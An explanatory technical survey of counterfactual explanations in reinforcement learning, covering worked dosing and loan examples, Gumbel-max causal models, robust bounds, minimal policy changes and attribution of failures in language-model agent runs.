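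The method simplifies the original problem, which requires a better reward than before, by maximising G − λD, where G is the new total reward and λ is a weight. As with other weighted objectives, the answer may not meet this requirement. The method also replaces the best run a policy could produce with the average run, because no standard algorithm optimises the best case. The paper argues that a policy with a high average will probably have a good best case too, although a risky treatment can have a better best case and a worse average. The average is still the more sensible target for advice, because nobody can choose to have the best run.

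The program then trains a policy with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. One neural network chooses the dose and two others estimate the future reward. TD3 uses the lower estimate to avoid overoptimism. Each state consists of the patient's glucose level, its rate of change and carbohydrate intake. Training ends after a set number of recorded runs, and the resulting policy applies to all of them. The distance penalty comes only at the end of each run, so it gives little information about which doses caused it. AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025) mentions this as a possible weakness for long tasks.

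The paper tests the method on a diabetes simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration and on a game about landing a spacecraft safely. The new policy got ten attempts for each recorded run in the test set, and the run counted as a success if at least one attempt earned a higher reward. The original policy also got new attempts for comparison. The last column shows the results when the policy has to take a fixed action in certain states.

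| Task | Original policy again | New policy | New policy with a fixed action in some states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin, one patient | 44% | 53% | 53% |
| Insulin, three patients | 39% | 44% | 48% |
| Lander, one gravity setting | 61% | 81% | 31% |
| Lander, three gravity settings | 50% | 82% | 42% |

The lander results are fairly strong, but the insulin results aren't. The insulin test used 18 recorded hours, so the difference between 44% and 53% is less than two hours. The original policy's success also shows that a higher reward needn't come from a better policy. The low lander results in the last column probably come from the fixed action, which sets both engine controls to zero whenever the craft has little sideways speed, so a craft falling straight down can't brake.

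The paper also checks whether the extra reward justifies the extra change in doses or thrust, compared with running the original policy again. The new policy offered the better trade-off in 67% of cases for one patient and 86% for three. For the lander, it did so in 38% of cases with one gravity setting and 94% with three.

### Cost, simulators and optimality

| Method | What it needs | Work for each new case | Guaranteed best answer |
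|---|---|---|---|
| StEP | Past cases and the model's decisions on them | One pass through the data per round | No |
| FastAR | The classifier and rules for how features change | One run of a trained policy | Only if a program solves the MDP exactly |
| FARE | The classifier, action costs and a causal graph | A short search, or none with E-FARE | No |
| RACCER | The agent and a simulator | 300 rounds of search | No |
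| ACTER | A simulator | 5 to 10 generations of 50 to 100 sequences | No |
| Continuous-action method | A simulator and recorded runs | One run of a trained policy, if the case resembles the training runs | No |

Training a policy takes a lot of computation, but applying it to each person afterwards takes very little, which suits a bank with thousands of applicants. An engineer who wants to understand one crash would do better with a new search, which doesn't depend on the crash resembling earlier ones.

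ACTER found no answer for 11% of the highway crashes, and its results don't show whether those crashes were unavoidable. With five possible actions at each of five steps, there are only 3,125 sequences, of which ACTER examines about 300. A program could try them all, which would identify the smallest change that would have prevented each crash, or prove that nothing in the last five steps would have. This quickly becomes impossible for longer sequences.

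The need for a simulator is a bigger restriction. Games and simulated cars already have one, and diabetes researchers have built theirs over years, but nothing comparable exists for most patients or loan applicants. FastAR and FARE instead require someone to specify how people's circumstances change, so their advice depends on those assumptions. ACTER also needs to replay the same random events with different actions. This is impossible for a real patient's week of treatment, so explaining what would have helped that patient requires inferring the unseen events from a causal model of that week.

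## Past decisions: the fewest changes that would have reached the outcome

The doctor in the three-week example has another patient, who gets a low dose in weeks 1 and 2 and is still ill in week 3. The doctor wants to know the fewest doses that would have had to be different for the patient to recover.

So far the doctor's model of the illness consists of transition probabilities, in which a low dose works with probability 0.3 and a high dose with probability 0.6. With these probabilities, two low doses give an average of 0.81 good weeks, so the doctor wouldn't need to change anything to meet a target of 0.8. But this patient had no good weeks on those doses, and he would have had none if exactly the same weeks had happened again.

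The probabilities also don't determine how likely a high dose was to work for someone who had just failed to respond to a low one. Suppose the noise term for each week is a number U, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and a low dose works if U is below 0.3. Several rules for when a high dose works would fit its 60% probability.

| When a high dose works | Chance that it would have worked for this patient in week 1 |
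|---|---|
| If U is below 0.6 | 43% |
| If a second, unrelated random number is below 0.6 | 60% |
| If U is above 0.4 | 86% |

The low dose failed, so U was at least 0.3. If the high dose works when U is below 0.6, the chance that it would have worked is 0.3 out of 0.7, or 43%. If it works when U is above 0.4, the chance is 0.6 out of 0.7, or 86%. As in the training course example, no trial can distinguish these rules, so the doctor needs an assumption about causes as well as data.

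### The Gumbel-max model

Tsirtsis and colleagues use a structural causal model (SCM) that Oberst and Sontag proposed in 2019, the Gumbel-max model. It gives every possible next state a score and picks the highest:

next state = the s′ with the largest log P(s′ | s, a) + G(s′).

Each G(s′) is an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. This distribution makes the probability of choosing each state exactly equal to its transition probability.

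On a low dose, "ill" starts with log 0.7 = −0.36 and "well" with log 0.3 = −1.20, so "well" wins only if its random number is at least 0.85 higher than the one for "ill". On a high dose, "ill" starts with −0.92 and "well" with −0.51, so "well" wins unless its random number is more than 0.41 lower. This patient stayed ill on the low dose, so his number for "well" minus his number for "ill" was below 0.85. A high dose would have worked if that difference was also above −0.41, which has a probability of 43% given that he stayed ill. When only two states are possible, the model always behaves like the first row of the table.

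Researchers like this model for its counterfactual stability, which means that the outcome can change to another one only if the new action makes that other outcome relatively more likely. For instance, if the low dose had worked, the model implies that a high dose would certainly have worked too. This is sensible for most drugs, but it is still an assumption.

With more than two states, Tsirtsis and colleagues estimate the probabilities by sampling. For every step, state and action, they draw 1,000 sets of random numbers consistent with what happened at that step, and count how many lead to each next state. The resulting counterfactual MDP has the same states, actions and rewards as the original, but its transition probabilities vary from step to step because the record contains different information about each one.

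### Counting the changes

Tsirtsis and colleagues then look for the policy with the highest expected return in the counterfactual MDP, provided that it never departs from the recorded actions more than k times. To enforce this limit, they add a counter to the state. Let h(s, r, c) be the best expected reward over the last r steps, starting from state s with c changes still available. If a is the recorded action at that step, then

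h(s, r, c) = the larger of

- R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′, r − 1, c), and
- the highest value of R(s, b) + Σ P(s′ | s, b) h(s′, r − 1, c − 1) over all other actions b.

The counter c is the number of changes left. Keeping the recorded action leaves c the same, and any other action lowers it by one. When c is 0, only the recorded action is available. The program starts at the last step and works backwards.

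For the doctor's patient, the last week is worth 1 if he is well and 0 if he is ill. In week 2, being well is worth 2, since he stays well. Being ill is worth 0 without a change, because the same low dose fails again, and 0.43 with one change. In week 1, a doctor with one change can save it for week 2, which is worth 0.43, or use it immediately, which is worth 0.43 × 2 = 0.86. With two changes, the doctor can also give a high dose in week 2 if the one in week 1 fails, which adds 0.57 × 0.43 = 0.24.

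| Changes allowed | Best policy | Expected good weeks for this patient | Average for all patients on these doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low doses, as recorded | 0 | 0.81 |
| 1 | High dose in week 1 | 0.86 | 1.32 |
| 2 | High dose in week 1, and in week 2 if still ill | 1.10 | 1.44 |

A target of 0.8 good weeks therefore takes one change. Tsirtsis and colleagues maximise the result for a fixed number of changes, whereas the doctor wants the fewest changes that reach a fixed result. One pass of the recursion solves both problems because it gives the best value for every number of changes up to k. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of actions, steps and allowed changes, and to the square of the number of states. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, covered in the previous section, based its definition partly on that of Tsirtsis and colleagues,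 but measures the size of the changes instead of counting them.

The policy can lead to different action sequences, depending on the unknown noise. In a simulated process with 20 states and 10 actions, the number of different sequences grew quickly with k when the process was very random. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore suggest keeping k small, so that a person can look at all the sequences.

Because only one change is allowed, a doctor who uses it in week 1 has to give the recorded low dose in week 2, even if the patient is already well. That does no harm in this example, but it might in a real treatment.

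### Therapy sessions

Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the method to data from 73 people with mild to moderate depression, who each attended 10 to 20 weekly sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy in a clinical trial. The state was the severity of symptoms on a five-level scale, and the action was the theme the therapist chose for the session from a list of 11. Each session scored from 1 to 5 points, with more points for milder symptoms.

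Changing up to three themes would have raised the expected total by more than 3% for only about 20% of people, and allowing more changes hardly helped. Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that most therapists chose almost optimally. But the result would be the same if the choice of theme had little effect on the following week's symptoms, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The data are also limited, with fewer than 1,400 week-to-week transitions for 55 combinations of severity and theme.

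The method may be more useful for picking out individual cases. For one patient, three changes would have raised the expected total by 9.5%. The suggested changes clustered around three sessions, the earliest of which was when the patient began to get worse after improving. The policy mostly replaced cognitive restructuring (examining and revising one's thoughts) with behavioural activation (taking up activities again). A clinical psychologist who had worked on the trial found this sensible because cognitive restructuring is very difficult when symptoms are severe.

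### Continuous measurements

*Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) extends the method from a questionnaire's five levels of severity to continuous measurements, such as blood pressure and oxygen levels in intensive care.

They assume that each action, together with the states before and after it, exactly determines the noise at that step, just as the loan applicant's salary and balance determined her personal term. Each alternative sequence of actions then has only one possible result, so the answer is a sequence of actions rather than a policy. Within the class of models they use, any two models that predict the same transitions also give the same counterfactuals, but the data can't show that a model in this class correctly describes a patient's body.

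The search becomes harder with continuous measurements, even though nothing is random. When there are few states, many action sequences lead to the same state, so the recursion can reuse its results. With continuous measurements, almost every sequence leads to a slightly different state, which leaves few results to reuse. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that the problem is NP-hard by showing that a fast solution would also solve the classic puzzle of whether a set of numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum.

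The search uses A*, a standard algorithm that expands the most promising partial sequence first. It ranks partial sequences by the reward so far plus an optimistic estimate of the reward still to come. If the estimates are never too low and are consistent from one step to the next, the first complete sequence it selects is the best one.

To get these estimates, they assume that similar patients who receive the same treatment under the same hidden conditions will still be fairly similar afterwards. The best achievable rewards from two states then differ by at most L times the distance between the states, where L is a constant for each time step. The program first computes upper limits for a set of reference states, taken from the record and from randomly altered sequences. For any other state, it takes each reference state's limit, adds L times the distance between the two states, and uses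 the lowest result.

With 12 steps, 25 possible treatments and up to three changes, there are more than 3 million sequences. A* did about as much work as it would take to try some 7,400 of them. In the worst case, though, A* has to try every sequence.

They tested it on the records of 15,992 intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each treatment combined one of five levels of intravenous fluids with one of five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The aim was to lower the total organ failure score over the stay. With three changes, the median improvement was only 5%, but for 176 patients, about 1%, it was at least 15%. For one of these patients, the changes found were to give more fluids early on and to replace some of the later fluids with vasopressors.

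Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez recommend that doctors review such cases, but they don't present the cases as errors. This caution is right because the model assumes that the records contain everything that affected both the treatment and the result. If doctors gave the highest doses to patients who looked worse than their measurements suggested, those doses will seem less effective than they are.

### When the alternative run leaves the record behind

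A recorded run is informative only about situations similar to those that occurred. Suppose a high dose in week 1 would have caused a severe reaction and put the patient in intensive care. After a week there, he would have moved to an ordinary ward with probability 0.6 and otherwise stayed. In reality he spent week 2 at home, and the only possible states in week 3 were being ill or well at home. He stayed ill, but this doesn't change the Gumbel-max model's estimate of the probability that he would have moved from intensive care to an ordinary ward, which is still 0.6.

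Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) prove in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* that the observation stops informing the counterfactual whenever the recorded and alternative situations have no possible next state in common. The observation gives information only about the random numbers for states that could have followed the recorded situation, and the alternative situation leads to none of those states. From then on, the method's counterfactual for this patient is a forecast for an average patient. This is more likely when the actions differ more from the recorded ones and when the run is longer.

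Their remedy is to consider only alternatives that stay close enough to the recorded run. They count a state and action as influenced by the observation if they share at least one possible next state with the recorded state and action at that time. Requiring this at every step would rule out nearly all alternatives, so they require only that some path leads back to an influenced step within a set number of steps. They remove the states and actions that break this rule from the counterfactual MDP, then run the recursion with the change counter as before. This also makes the problem smaller. In a simulated sepsis treatment, a limit of six steps cut the number of states from 6,996 to 3,477.

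A strict limit can rule out every improvement. In one recorded run, an agent crossing a grid fell into a dangerous square at the third step and stayed there. Every path permitted under a limit of six steps or fewer also ended in that square, but the agent could reach the goal with a limit of seven.

Another of their examples suggests that the rule is sometimes too strict. One person in a group of ten is infected, and the recorded policy does nothing for seven steps. If the alternative run may lose the record's influence completely, vaccinating the infected person at the start is the only change needed. In this model, vaccination removes them from the group and ends the epidemic. The influence rule excludes this answer when the limit is short. But once nobody is infected, chance no longer affects the outcome, so the doctor doesn't need any information about the noise. The rule should exclude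 answers that depend on noise the record doesn't reveal, and losing influence is only a rough sign of that dependence.

### Many causal models for one record

The 60% figure in the intensive care example depends on the Gumbel-max model's assumption that the patient's luck at home is unrelated to their luck in intensive care. The same hidden weakness could affect both. In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) calculate the range of answers over all causal models that fit the transition probabilities. For this patient, the chance of leaving intensive care could be from 43% to 86%.

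To cover every causal model, Lally and colleagues treat each possible value of the noise as a complete lookup table that lists the next state for every state and action. A causal model is then a set of weights on these tables that reproduces the known transition probabilities. A program could search for the weights that minimize or maximize a counterfactual probability, but a grid with 16 squares and four actions has about 10⁷⁷ tables. They prove that short formulas give the same minimum and maximum, using only the transition probabilities of the recorded situation and the alternative one.

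Without further assumptions the ranges can be too wide to be useful, so they add two assumptions, counterfactual stability and what they call monotonicity. Monotonicity means that an outcome that happened can't become less likely in the alternative run, and a possible outcome that didn't happen can't become more likely. For the patient who stayed ill on a low dose, monotonicity rules out the 86% figure, because recovery was possible and didn't happen. The chance that a high dose would have worked is then between 43% and 60%. A doctor who thinks monotonicity is wrong for a particular drug can drop it and use the wider range.

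The Gumbel-max model can break monotonicity when there are more than two states. In one example, the recorded situation leads to states 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, and state 1 occurs. An alternative situation leads to state 0 with a probability of 40% and state 2 with a probability of 60%. States 0 and 2 were equally likely in the recorded situation and neither occurred, so there seems to be no reason to revise their probabilities in the alternative situation. The Gumbel-max model nevertheless changes them to 35% and 65%. Under monotonicity neither probability can rise, and since they must sum to 100%, they stay at 40% and 60%.

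Lally and colleagues then choose the policy with the best expected return under the least favourable model in the range. In the simulated sepsis treatment, where discharge earns 1,000 points and death loses 1,000, this robust policy had an average worst-case value of 1,660, against −85 for the Gumbel-max policy. The robust policy is bound to do well on this measure because it is chosen to maximise the worst case. For one patient who died, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average over the possible models, though neither policy reliably improved on what had happened.

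### Minimal robust interventions

Even the ranges are calculated as if the transition probabilities were known exactly, when in practice people estimate them from data. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, by the same three researchers, accounts for both the statistical uncertainty in these estimates and the causal uncertainty.

The method replaces each transition probability with a confidence interval, chosen so that all the intervals contain their true values with a probability of, say, 90%. It then finds the lowest and highest value each counterfactual probability can take, across every set of transition probabilities within the intervals and every causal model that fits them. The resulting ranges contain the true counterfactual probabilities with the same 90% confidence.

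Suppose the data show only that a low dose works 25% to 35% of the time and a high dose 55% to 65%. The lowest chance that a high dose would have worked for the doctor's patient is

1 − P(ill | high dose) / P(ill | low dose).

This chance is lowest when the high dose fails as often as possible (45% of the time) and the low dose fails as rarely as possible (65% of the time), which gives 1 − 0.45/0.65 = 31%. The highest chance is 65%.

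The goal is then what the paper calls a minimal robust counterfactual intervention. For a target return λ, this is a policy that

- never changes more than k* of the recorded actions,
- has an expected return of at least λ even in the worst case, and
- can't be replaced by a policy with a smaller limit on changes that also meets λ in the worst case.

The program finds it with a recursion like the one above, except that it assumes the worst about every transition:

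V(s, t, k) = max over a of min over P of [R(s, a) + Σ P(s′) V(s′, t + 1, k′)].

Here k is the number of changes left, and k′ is k if a is the recorded action and k − 1 if it isn't. The minimum is over all transition probabilities within that step's ranges, so the worst next states get as much probability as the ranges allow. The answer is the smallest k for which V at the start is at least λ.

For the patient, a high dose in week 1 now guarantees an expected 0.62 good weeks, and a second high dose if needed raises this to 0.83. Reaching the target of 0.8 therefore takes two changes, whereas one was enough when the probabilities were exact. A minimal robust intervention is the fewest changes guaranteed to reach the target given the evidence. This may be more than the fewest that would have worked, so the second change may have been unnecessary. If no policy meets the target in the worst case,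 the doctor can't conclude that the patient was beyond help, because better data might narrow the probability ranges.

For a run that went well, the same calculation can use the best case in place of the worst to find the fewest changes that would have brought the return below the target. This identifies the actions responsible for the success.

#### Tests against the Gumbel-max model

The paper's experiments use simulated tasks whose true transition probabilities are known. One is Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses a 16-square grid to fetch a frisbee. It earns 100 points for reaching the frisbee and loses 100 for falling into a hole. The researchers estimated the intervals from 100,000 simulated runs, then computed policies for 100 recorded runs. They let each policy change all but one of the actions and measured its expected return under the least favourable causal model.

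| Task | Robust policy, exact probabilities | Robust policy, estimated from data | Gumbel-max policy, estimated from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 34.7 | 34.6 | −4.80 |
| Grid, 90% of moves go as intended | 283 | 283 | 227 |
| Grid, 40% of moves go as intended | −21.1 | −21.9 | −56.6 |
| Aircraft avoiding a collision | −11.1 | −24.6 | −78.3 |

On Frozen Lake, having to estimate the probabilities barely affected the robust policy, while relying on the Gumbel-max model lowered the worst case by nearly 40 points. The Gumbel-max model also often underestimated how many changes a target required. A doctor using it might conclude that changing one dose would have been enough when the evidence doesn't support that.

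These tasks are small, and the researchers had far more data than a hospital would. On the grid where 90% of moves go as intended, they checked the ranges for a policy whose true average return is 333. The average lower and upper limits were 241 and 389 with a million simulated runs, and 183 and 398 with 10,000. The ranges should be much wider for a hospital with 10,000 records and many more states than this 16-square grid. The method also assumes that the possible transitions are known and that no hidden factor affects both the actions and the results.

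#### Avoiding the fire and reaching the goal

The grid task shows how the answer depends on the target. The agent starts in the top left corner and earns 100 points for reaching the goal in the bottom right. If it enters the fire in the middle, it loses 100 points and the run ends. In one recorded run, the agent walks into the fire.

If the policy may change only one action, it changes the second action so that the agent moves back towards the start. Most of the alternative runs then avoid the fire, but none reach the goal. If the policy may change two actions, it keeps the second action as it was and changes the step that led into the fire. Over 60% of runs then reach the goal, even under an unfavourable causal model.

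The reason is probably that every other action has to stay as recorded. The actions recorded after the agent fell into the fire had no effect at the time, so they would not guide an agent that had avoided it. With one change, the agent's safest option is to be far from the fire while it repeats those actions. With two changes, it can step around the fire and still correct its course once.

Asking only how to avoid the disaster gives the one-change answer, which is true but leaves out the obvious mistake of stepping into the fire. That mistake appears in the two-change answer. It therefore seems sensible to look at the results for several targets, or several values of k, before deciding which action was at fault.

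### Runs of language-model agents

Developers have begun to ask the same question about software agents built on language models, which carry out tasks in many steps, such as searching the web or running code. In *FALAT*, Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026) define the cause of a failed run as the smallest set of steps whose correction would have led to the expected output. Unlike the k-change limit, this definition allows later steps to adapt to the correction. Their program narrows down the candidates by tracing which steps relied on earlier errors, then checks whether fixing each remaining one would be enough. On a benchmark of failed runs, it outperformed earlier methods, identifying the right step in 46.0% of the computer-generated cases and 29.1% of the harder, hand-crafted ones.

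In *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes three small corrections to a step in a failed run, and the program works out what would follow from each. If any correction turns the failure into a success, the program counts the step as responsible for the failure and keeps the successful correction that changes the wording least. It found repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. However, it could rerun the later steps only on the programming tasks, which account for 201 of the repairs. It predicted the outcome for the other 354.

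Reruns also have the problem the doctor faced. If the later steps involve chance, a rerun draws new noise and may succeed by luck. If an agent would succeed half the time on any second attempt, at least one of three reruns would succeed 87.5% of the time, and almost any step would look responsible. One way around this is to compare how often the agent succeeds with and without the change. According to *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), a method called Causal Agent Replay estimates how changing a step shifts the whole distribution of outcomes.

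Runs of these agents also diverge quickly after one action changes. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed a web agent's chosen first action from its options and ran it again. At the next step, the agent made the same choice as in the original run in only 28% of cases, and the pages reached in the two runs shared about half their words.

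Language models are easier to analyse than patients in one respect, because they choose each word, or piece of a word, at random from known probabilities. If a developer uses Gumbel noise to make these choices, the Gumbel-max model describes how the agent actually works. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) uses this to examine what an agent would have done if the user had worded the request differently, although the model of the agent's surroundings must still be estimated. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) argues that keeping the noise fixed for each word doesn't ensure that the alternative action has a consistent meaning.

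*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) argues that fixed noise is unnecessary. In its framework, counterfactual probabilities have the same form as ordinary ones, so developers can generate counterfactuals without access to a particular sampling method. The paper suggests using the framework for MDPs too, but says this needs more work because models of patients and other real processes often leave out hidden variables.

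## Changing a whole policy to reach a target

A doctor who has worked out which doses would have helped one patient still has to decide how to treat the next one. The answer for the first patient depends on how his illness happened to unfold and may not suit anyone else, so the doctor needs a policy for treating future patients.

Suppose the doctor gives a low dose whenever a patient is ill, which leads to an average of 0.81 good weeks, and wants to raise the average to 1.3. If the doctor instead gives a high dose with probability p whenever a patient is ill, each dose works with probability w = 0.3 + 0.3p, and the average number of good weeks is

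w + 1 − (1 − w)² = 3w − w².

This reaches 1.3 when p is about 0.75. If the policy can depend only on whether the patient is ill, and not on the week, the smallest change is to give a high dose about three times out of four.

The doctor changed the policy in only one state, "ill", but this can affect two doses for the same patient. Tsirtsis and colleagues, who limit the number of changed actions in one recorded run, would count two changes. The policy-level answer also requires no assumption about the noise, because an average over future patients depends only on the transition probabilities.

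### An impatient loan client

Kobialka and colleagues look for the smallest change to a policy, which they call a strategy, that keeps the probability of an unwanted outcome within a limit. In their main example, a client going through a bank's loan procedure has to make a choice in four situations.

| Situation | Choices | What the impatient client does |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Apply alone, or consult the bank first | Always applies alone |
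| Mistake in the form | Consult the bank, or quit | Quits 80% of the time |
| After a consultation | Apply, or quit | Always quits |
| Application sent back for rework | Resubmit, or quit | Quits 70% of the time |

Clients who apply alone make a mistake in the form 5% of the time. The bank accepts half of the correct applications immediately and sends the other half back. It accepts 80% of resubmitted applications, and quitting counts as a rejection.

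If the impatient client makes a mistake, they always end up quitting, either immediately or after the consultation. Otherwise they have a 50% chance of having to rework the application, and then they either quit or resubmit and risk a final refusal. The probability of rejection is

0.95 × 0.5 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) + 0.05 = 0.411.

The client wants the probability of rejection to be at most 0.2. The smallest change that achieves this is to quit 14% of the time, instead of 70%, when the bank sends the application back. The probability of rejection is then 0.95 × 0.5 × (0.14 + 0.86 × 0.2) + 0.05, or about 0.198.

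This is sensible advice, but someone who applies for one loan can't literally quit 14% of the time, and has no reason to want to. The method produces that figure because it keeps as much of the old behaviour as the limit allows. A client who never quit at this stage would have a rejection probability of only 14.5%.

The client could reduce the probability of rejection further, to 10% or less, by consulting the bank before applying, because the bank immediately accepts 90% of applications that follow a consultation. But this requires the client to behave differently in two situations, so the method selects the other answer.

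### Three distances between strategies

To compare two strategies, Kobialka and colleagues first measure how much the client's behaviour changes in each state. They take half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities, which is the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others. In the rework state, 0.56 moves from quitting to resubmitting. They then combine the states in three ways:

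- d₀ is the number of states where behaviour changes, here 1.
- d₁ is the average change, here 0.14.
- d∞ is the largest change in any state, here 0.56.

The 0.14 is an average over the four states where the client has a choice. Their formula divides by the total number of states, which would give 0.06.

The problem is then

minimise r₀d₀ + r₁d₁ + r∞d∞ subject to P(reach t) ≤ γ,

where t is the unwanted state, γ is the limit, and the weights r₀, r₁ and r∞ are all 1 in the experiments.

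The distances can favour different answers. If only the largest change mattered, the client would do best to quit less often in all three situations where they can quit, which would reduce the largest change from 0.56 to about 0.51. But with equal weights, the number of changed states matters most. Neither of the other two distances can exceed 1, so changing an extra state is worthwhile only if it lowers their sum by more than 1. This weighting suits advice to people, who will probably find one large change easier to remember than three moderate ones.

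The method makes an answer actionable by varying only the choices that the client controls. In the example, the bank's decisions are fixed probabilities, so the search can't recommend that the bank be more generous. For real procedures, whether an answer is actionable depends on whether the people who build the model assign each action to whoever controls it.

### Why the search is difficult

To enforce the limit, the program needs the probability of ending in t from every state. It gets these probabilities from a set of equations, one for each state s:

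p_s = Σ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) p_s′.

The sum runs over all actions a and next states s′, and p_t is 1. Both the action probabilities π(a | s) and the rejection probabilities p_s′ are unknown, so each equation multiplies unknowns. This makes the problem non-convex, meaning that a weighted average of two valid solutions may not be valid.

The loan procedure shows why. One client applies alone and always resubmits, with a 14.5% chance of rejection. Another always consults the bank before applying but otherwise behaves like the impatient client, with a chance of 10% or less. Both are within the 20% limit. A client whose strategy is halfway between these two in every state consults first half the time, quits after half of the consultations, and quits 35% of the time when the bank sends an application back. This client's chance of rejection is about 40%. Each original strategy stays within the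 limit because its choices work together, and averaging the strategies mixes choices that don't.

Non-convexity doesn't by itself rule out polynomial-time algorithms, although Kobialka and colleagues say it does. Finding the strategy with the lowest chance of rejection involves the same products of unknowns, and standard methods solve it quickly. The researchers leave a closer study of the problem's complexity to future work.

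Part of the difficulty is probably choosing which states to change. Once these are chosen, finding the best policy that changes only those states is an ordinary decision problem. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) shows how to set it up. The agent makes a decision only in the chosen states, and after each decision it follows the old policy until it next reaches one of them. All the reward it collects in between counts as the reward for that decision. For the loan client, if only the rework state may change, the best policy is never to quit there. This gives 14.5%, so changing that state alone is enough to meet a limit of 20% but not one of 10%. With four states to choose from, a program could try all 15 combinations, but each extra state roughly doubles the number.

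### Run times on bank and music data

Kobialka and colleagues used a general-purpose solver to test their method on models they built from real records. Two of the models, with 129 and 158 states, are based on loan applications at a bank. For each model, they generated ten random starting strategies and tried 11 limits, from 0.0001 to 1. The solver took about a second on average and never more than about five seconds.

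The larger models come from 10,000 Spotify listening sessions, where the unwanted outcome is a session ending before 15 songs. Kobialka and colleagues built ten models from each of ten sample sizes and stopped the solver after 30 minutes. The table shows the results at limits of 0.2 and 0.3. Each row covers 200 problems, except the last, which covers six sample sizes with 200 problems each.

| Share of sessions used | Average number of states | Smallest change found | Some valid change found | No solution exists | Out of time |
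|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,703 | 10 | 0 | 188 | 2 |
| 20% | 7,972 | 7 | 9 | 143 | 41 |
| 30% | 9,379 | 3 | 17 | 120 | 60 |
| 40% | 10,603 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 194 |
| 50% to 100% | 11,581 to 14,860 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,200 |

With limits of 0.4 and above, the solver finished in seconds, but these problems were trivial because the starting strategy already met the limit. With the two strictest limits, it either proved that no strategy could meet them or ran out of time. The solver therefore found a necessary change and proved it was the smallest possible in only 20 of the 11,000 problems on the music data.

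Kobialka and colleagues conclude that their method is efficient for models with up to 10,000 states. The results support this for models the size of the bank's, but for the music data they mostly show that the solver can recognise trivial and impossible problems. A program could identify the impossible problems much faster by first computing the lowest probability any strategy can achieve. Users who don't need the smallest change can ask for any strategy within a chosen distance of the old one, which takes less computation.

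The program outputs a list of changes. For one strategy in the bank data, it reports a 0.64 probability of a negative outcome, which changing two states would lower to 0.09. It recommends that the client mostly continue with the process instead of cancelling after the first offer. This makes the policy much easier to read, since the client sees two entries instead of all 129. However, one of the recommended actions is "Nabellen", Dutch for making a follow-up call. The bank presumably makes that call, so the client may not be able to act on the advice.

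They also extended the method to produce several strategies, using the same determinant as DiCE to keep them different. On the bank data and a third small dataset, each new strategy was about as close to the original as the earlier ones were, and it changed actions that they had left unchanged.

The method needs no structural causal model, but it takes the transition probabilities as given. If mainly clients with strong applications resubmit, the 80% acceptance rate overstates an impatient client's chance of being accepted after resubmitting.

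### Retraining a network towards a target return

A solver that gives every state its own variables can't handle a simulated spacecraft, whose position and speed can take endlessly many values. In such tasks the policy is usually a neural network that takes in the state and gives a probability for each action. Deshmukh, Srivatsan and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, explain such policies by retraining them. Their method, COUNTERPOL, is the one described earlier that aims for a target return R* and penalises departures from the original policy π₀. It minimises

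|J(π) − R*| + k × KL(π₀, π),

where J(π) is the new policy's expected return and k is a weight.

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In a single state it is

Σ π₀(a) log(π₀(a) / π(a)),

summed over the actions. It is zero if the two policies agree, and it gets large if the new policy rarely takes an action that the old one often took. The change at the loan client's rework stage has a divergence of 0.81, and never quitting there would have an infinite one. COUNTERPOL averages the divergence over the states that the new policy visits, so a change in a state it rarely visits adds little.

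Unlike a count of changed states, this measure favours many small changes over a few big ones, because halving a small change cuts its divergence to about a quarter. The resulting changes are therefore unlikely to be confined to a few states.

To reduce the objective, the program has to know how the average return depends on the network's weights, and it estimates this from experience. It runs the current policy for several episodes, usually ten, and averages the returns. If the average is close enough to the target, it stops. Otherwise, it looks at each action the policy took and adds up the rewards that followed. When the average return is below the target, the program adjusts the weights to make actions with high subsequent rewards more likely. When it is above the target, the program does the reverse. The formula is

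gradient of |J − R*| = sign(J − R*) × gradient of J,

and the gradient of J is the one that ordinary policy-gradient training uses. Each adjustment also includes a pull towards the reference policy from the KL term.

This pull can be strong enough to keep the policy from reaching the target. In most tasks, Deshmukh and colleagues therefore replace the reference with the current policy after every ten adjustments and measure the next adjustments from there.

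### Results on CartPole and LunarLander

In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and the return measures how long it succeeds, up to 500. Deshmukh and colleagues took three policies from different stages of training and gave each three targets. The table shows the average return after retraining and, in brackets, the average number of times the reference moved.

| Original return | Target 50 | Target 250 | Target 450 |
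|---|---|---|---|
| 235.6 | 48.6 (278) | 245.0 (10) | 450.6 (303) |
| 368.2 | 48.2 (108) | 245.5 (1,340) | 453.5 (69) |
| 500.0 | 56.4 (833) | 246.0 (721) | 452.1 (557) |

The method reached every target to within the chosen tolerance of 10 points. The paper also reports that closer targets need fewer moves of the reference, but the middle row doesn't fit this, since going from 368 to 250 took twelve times as many moves as going from 368 to 50. The weight k had to range from 1 to 100,000 across tasks, presumably in part because rewards come in different units.

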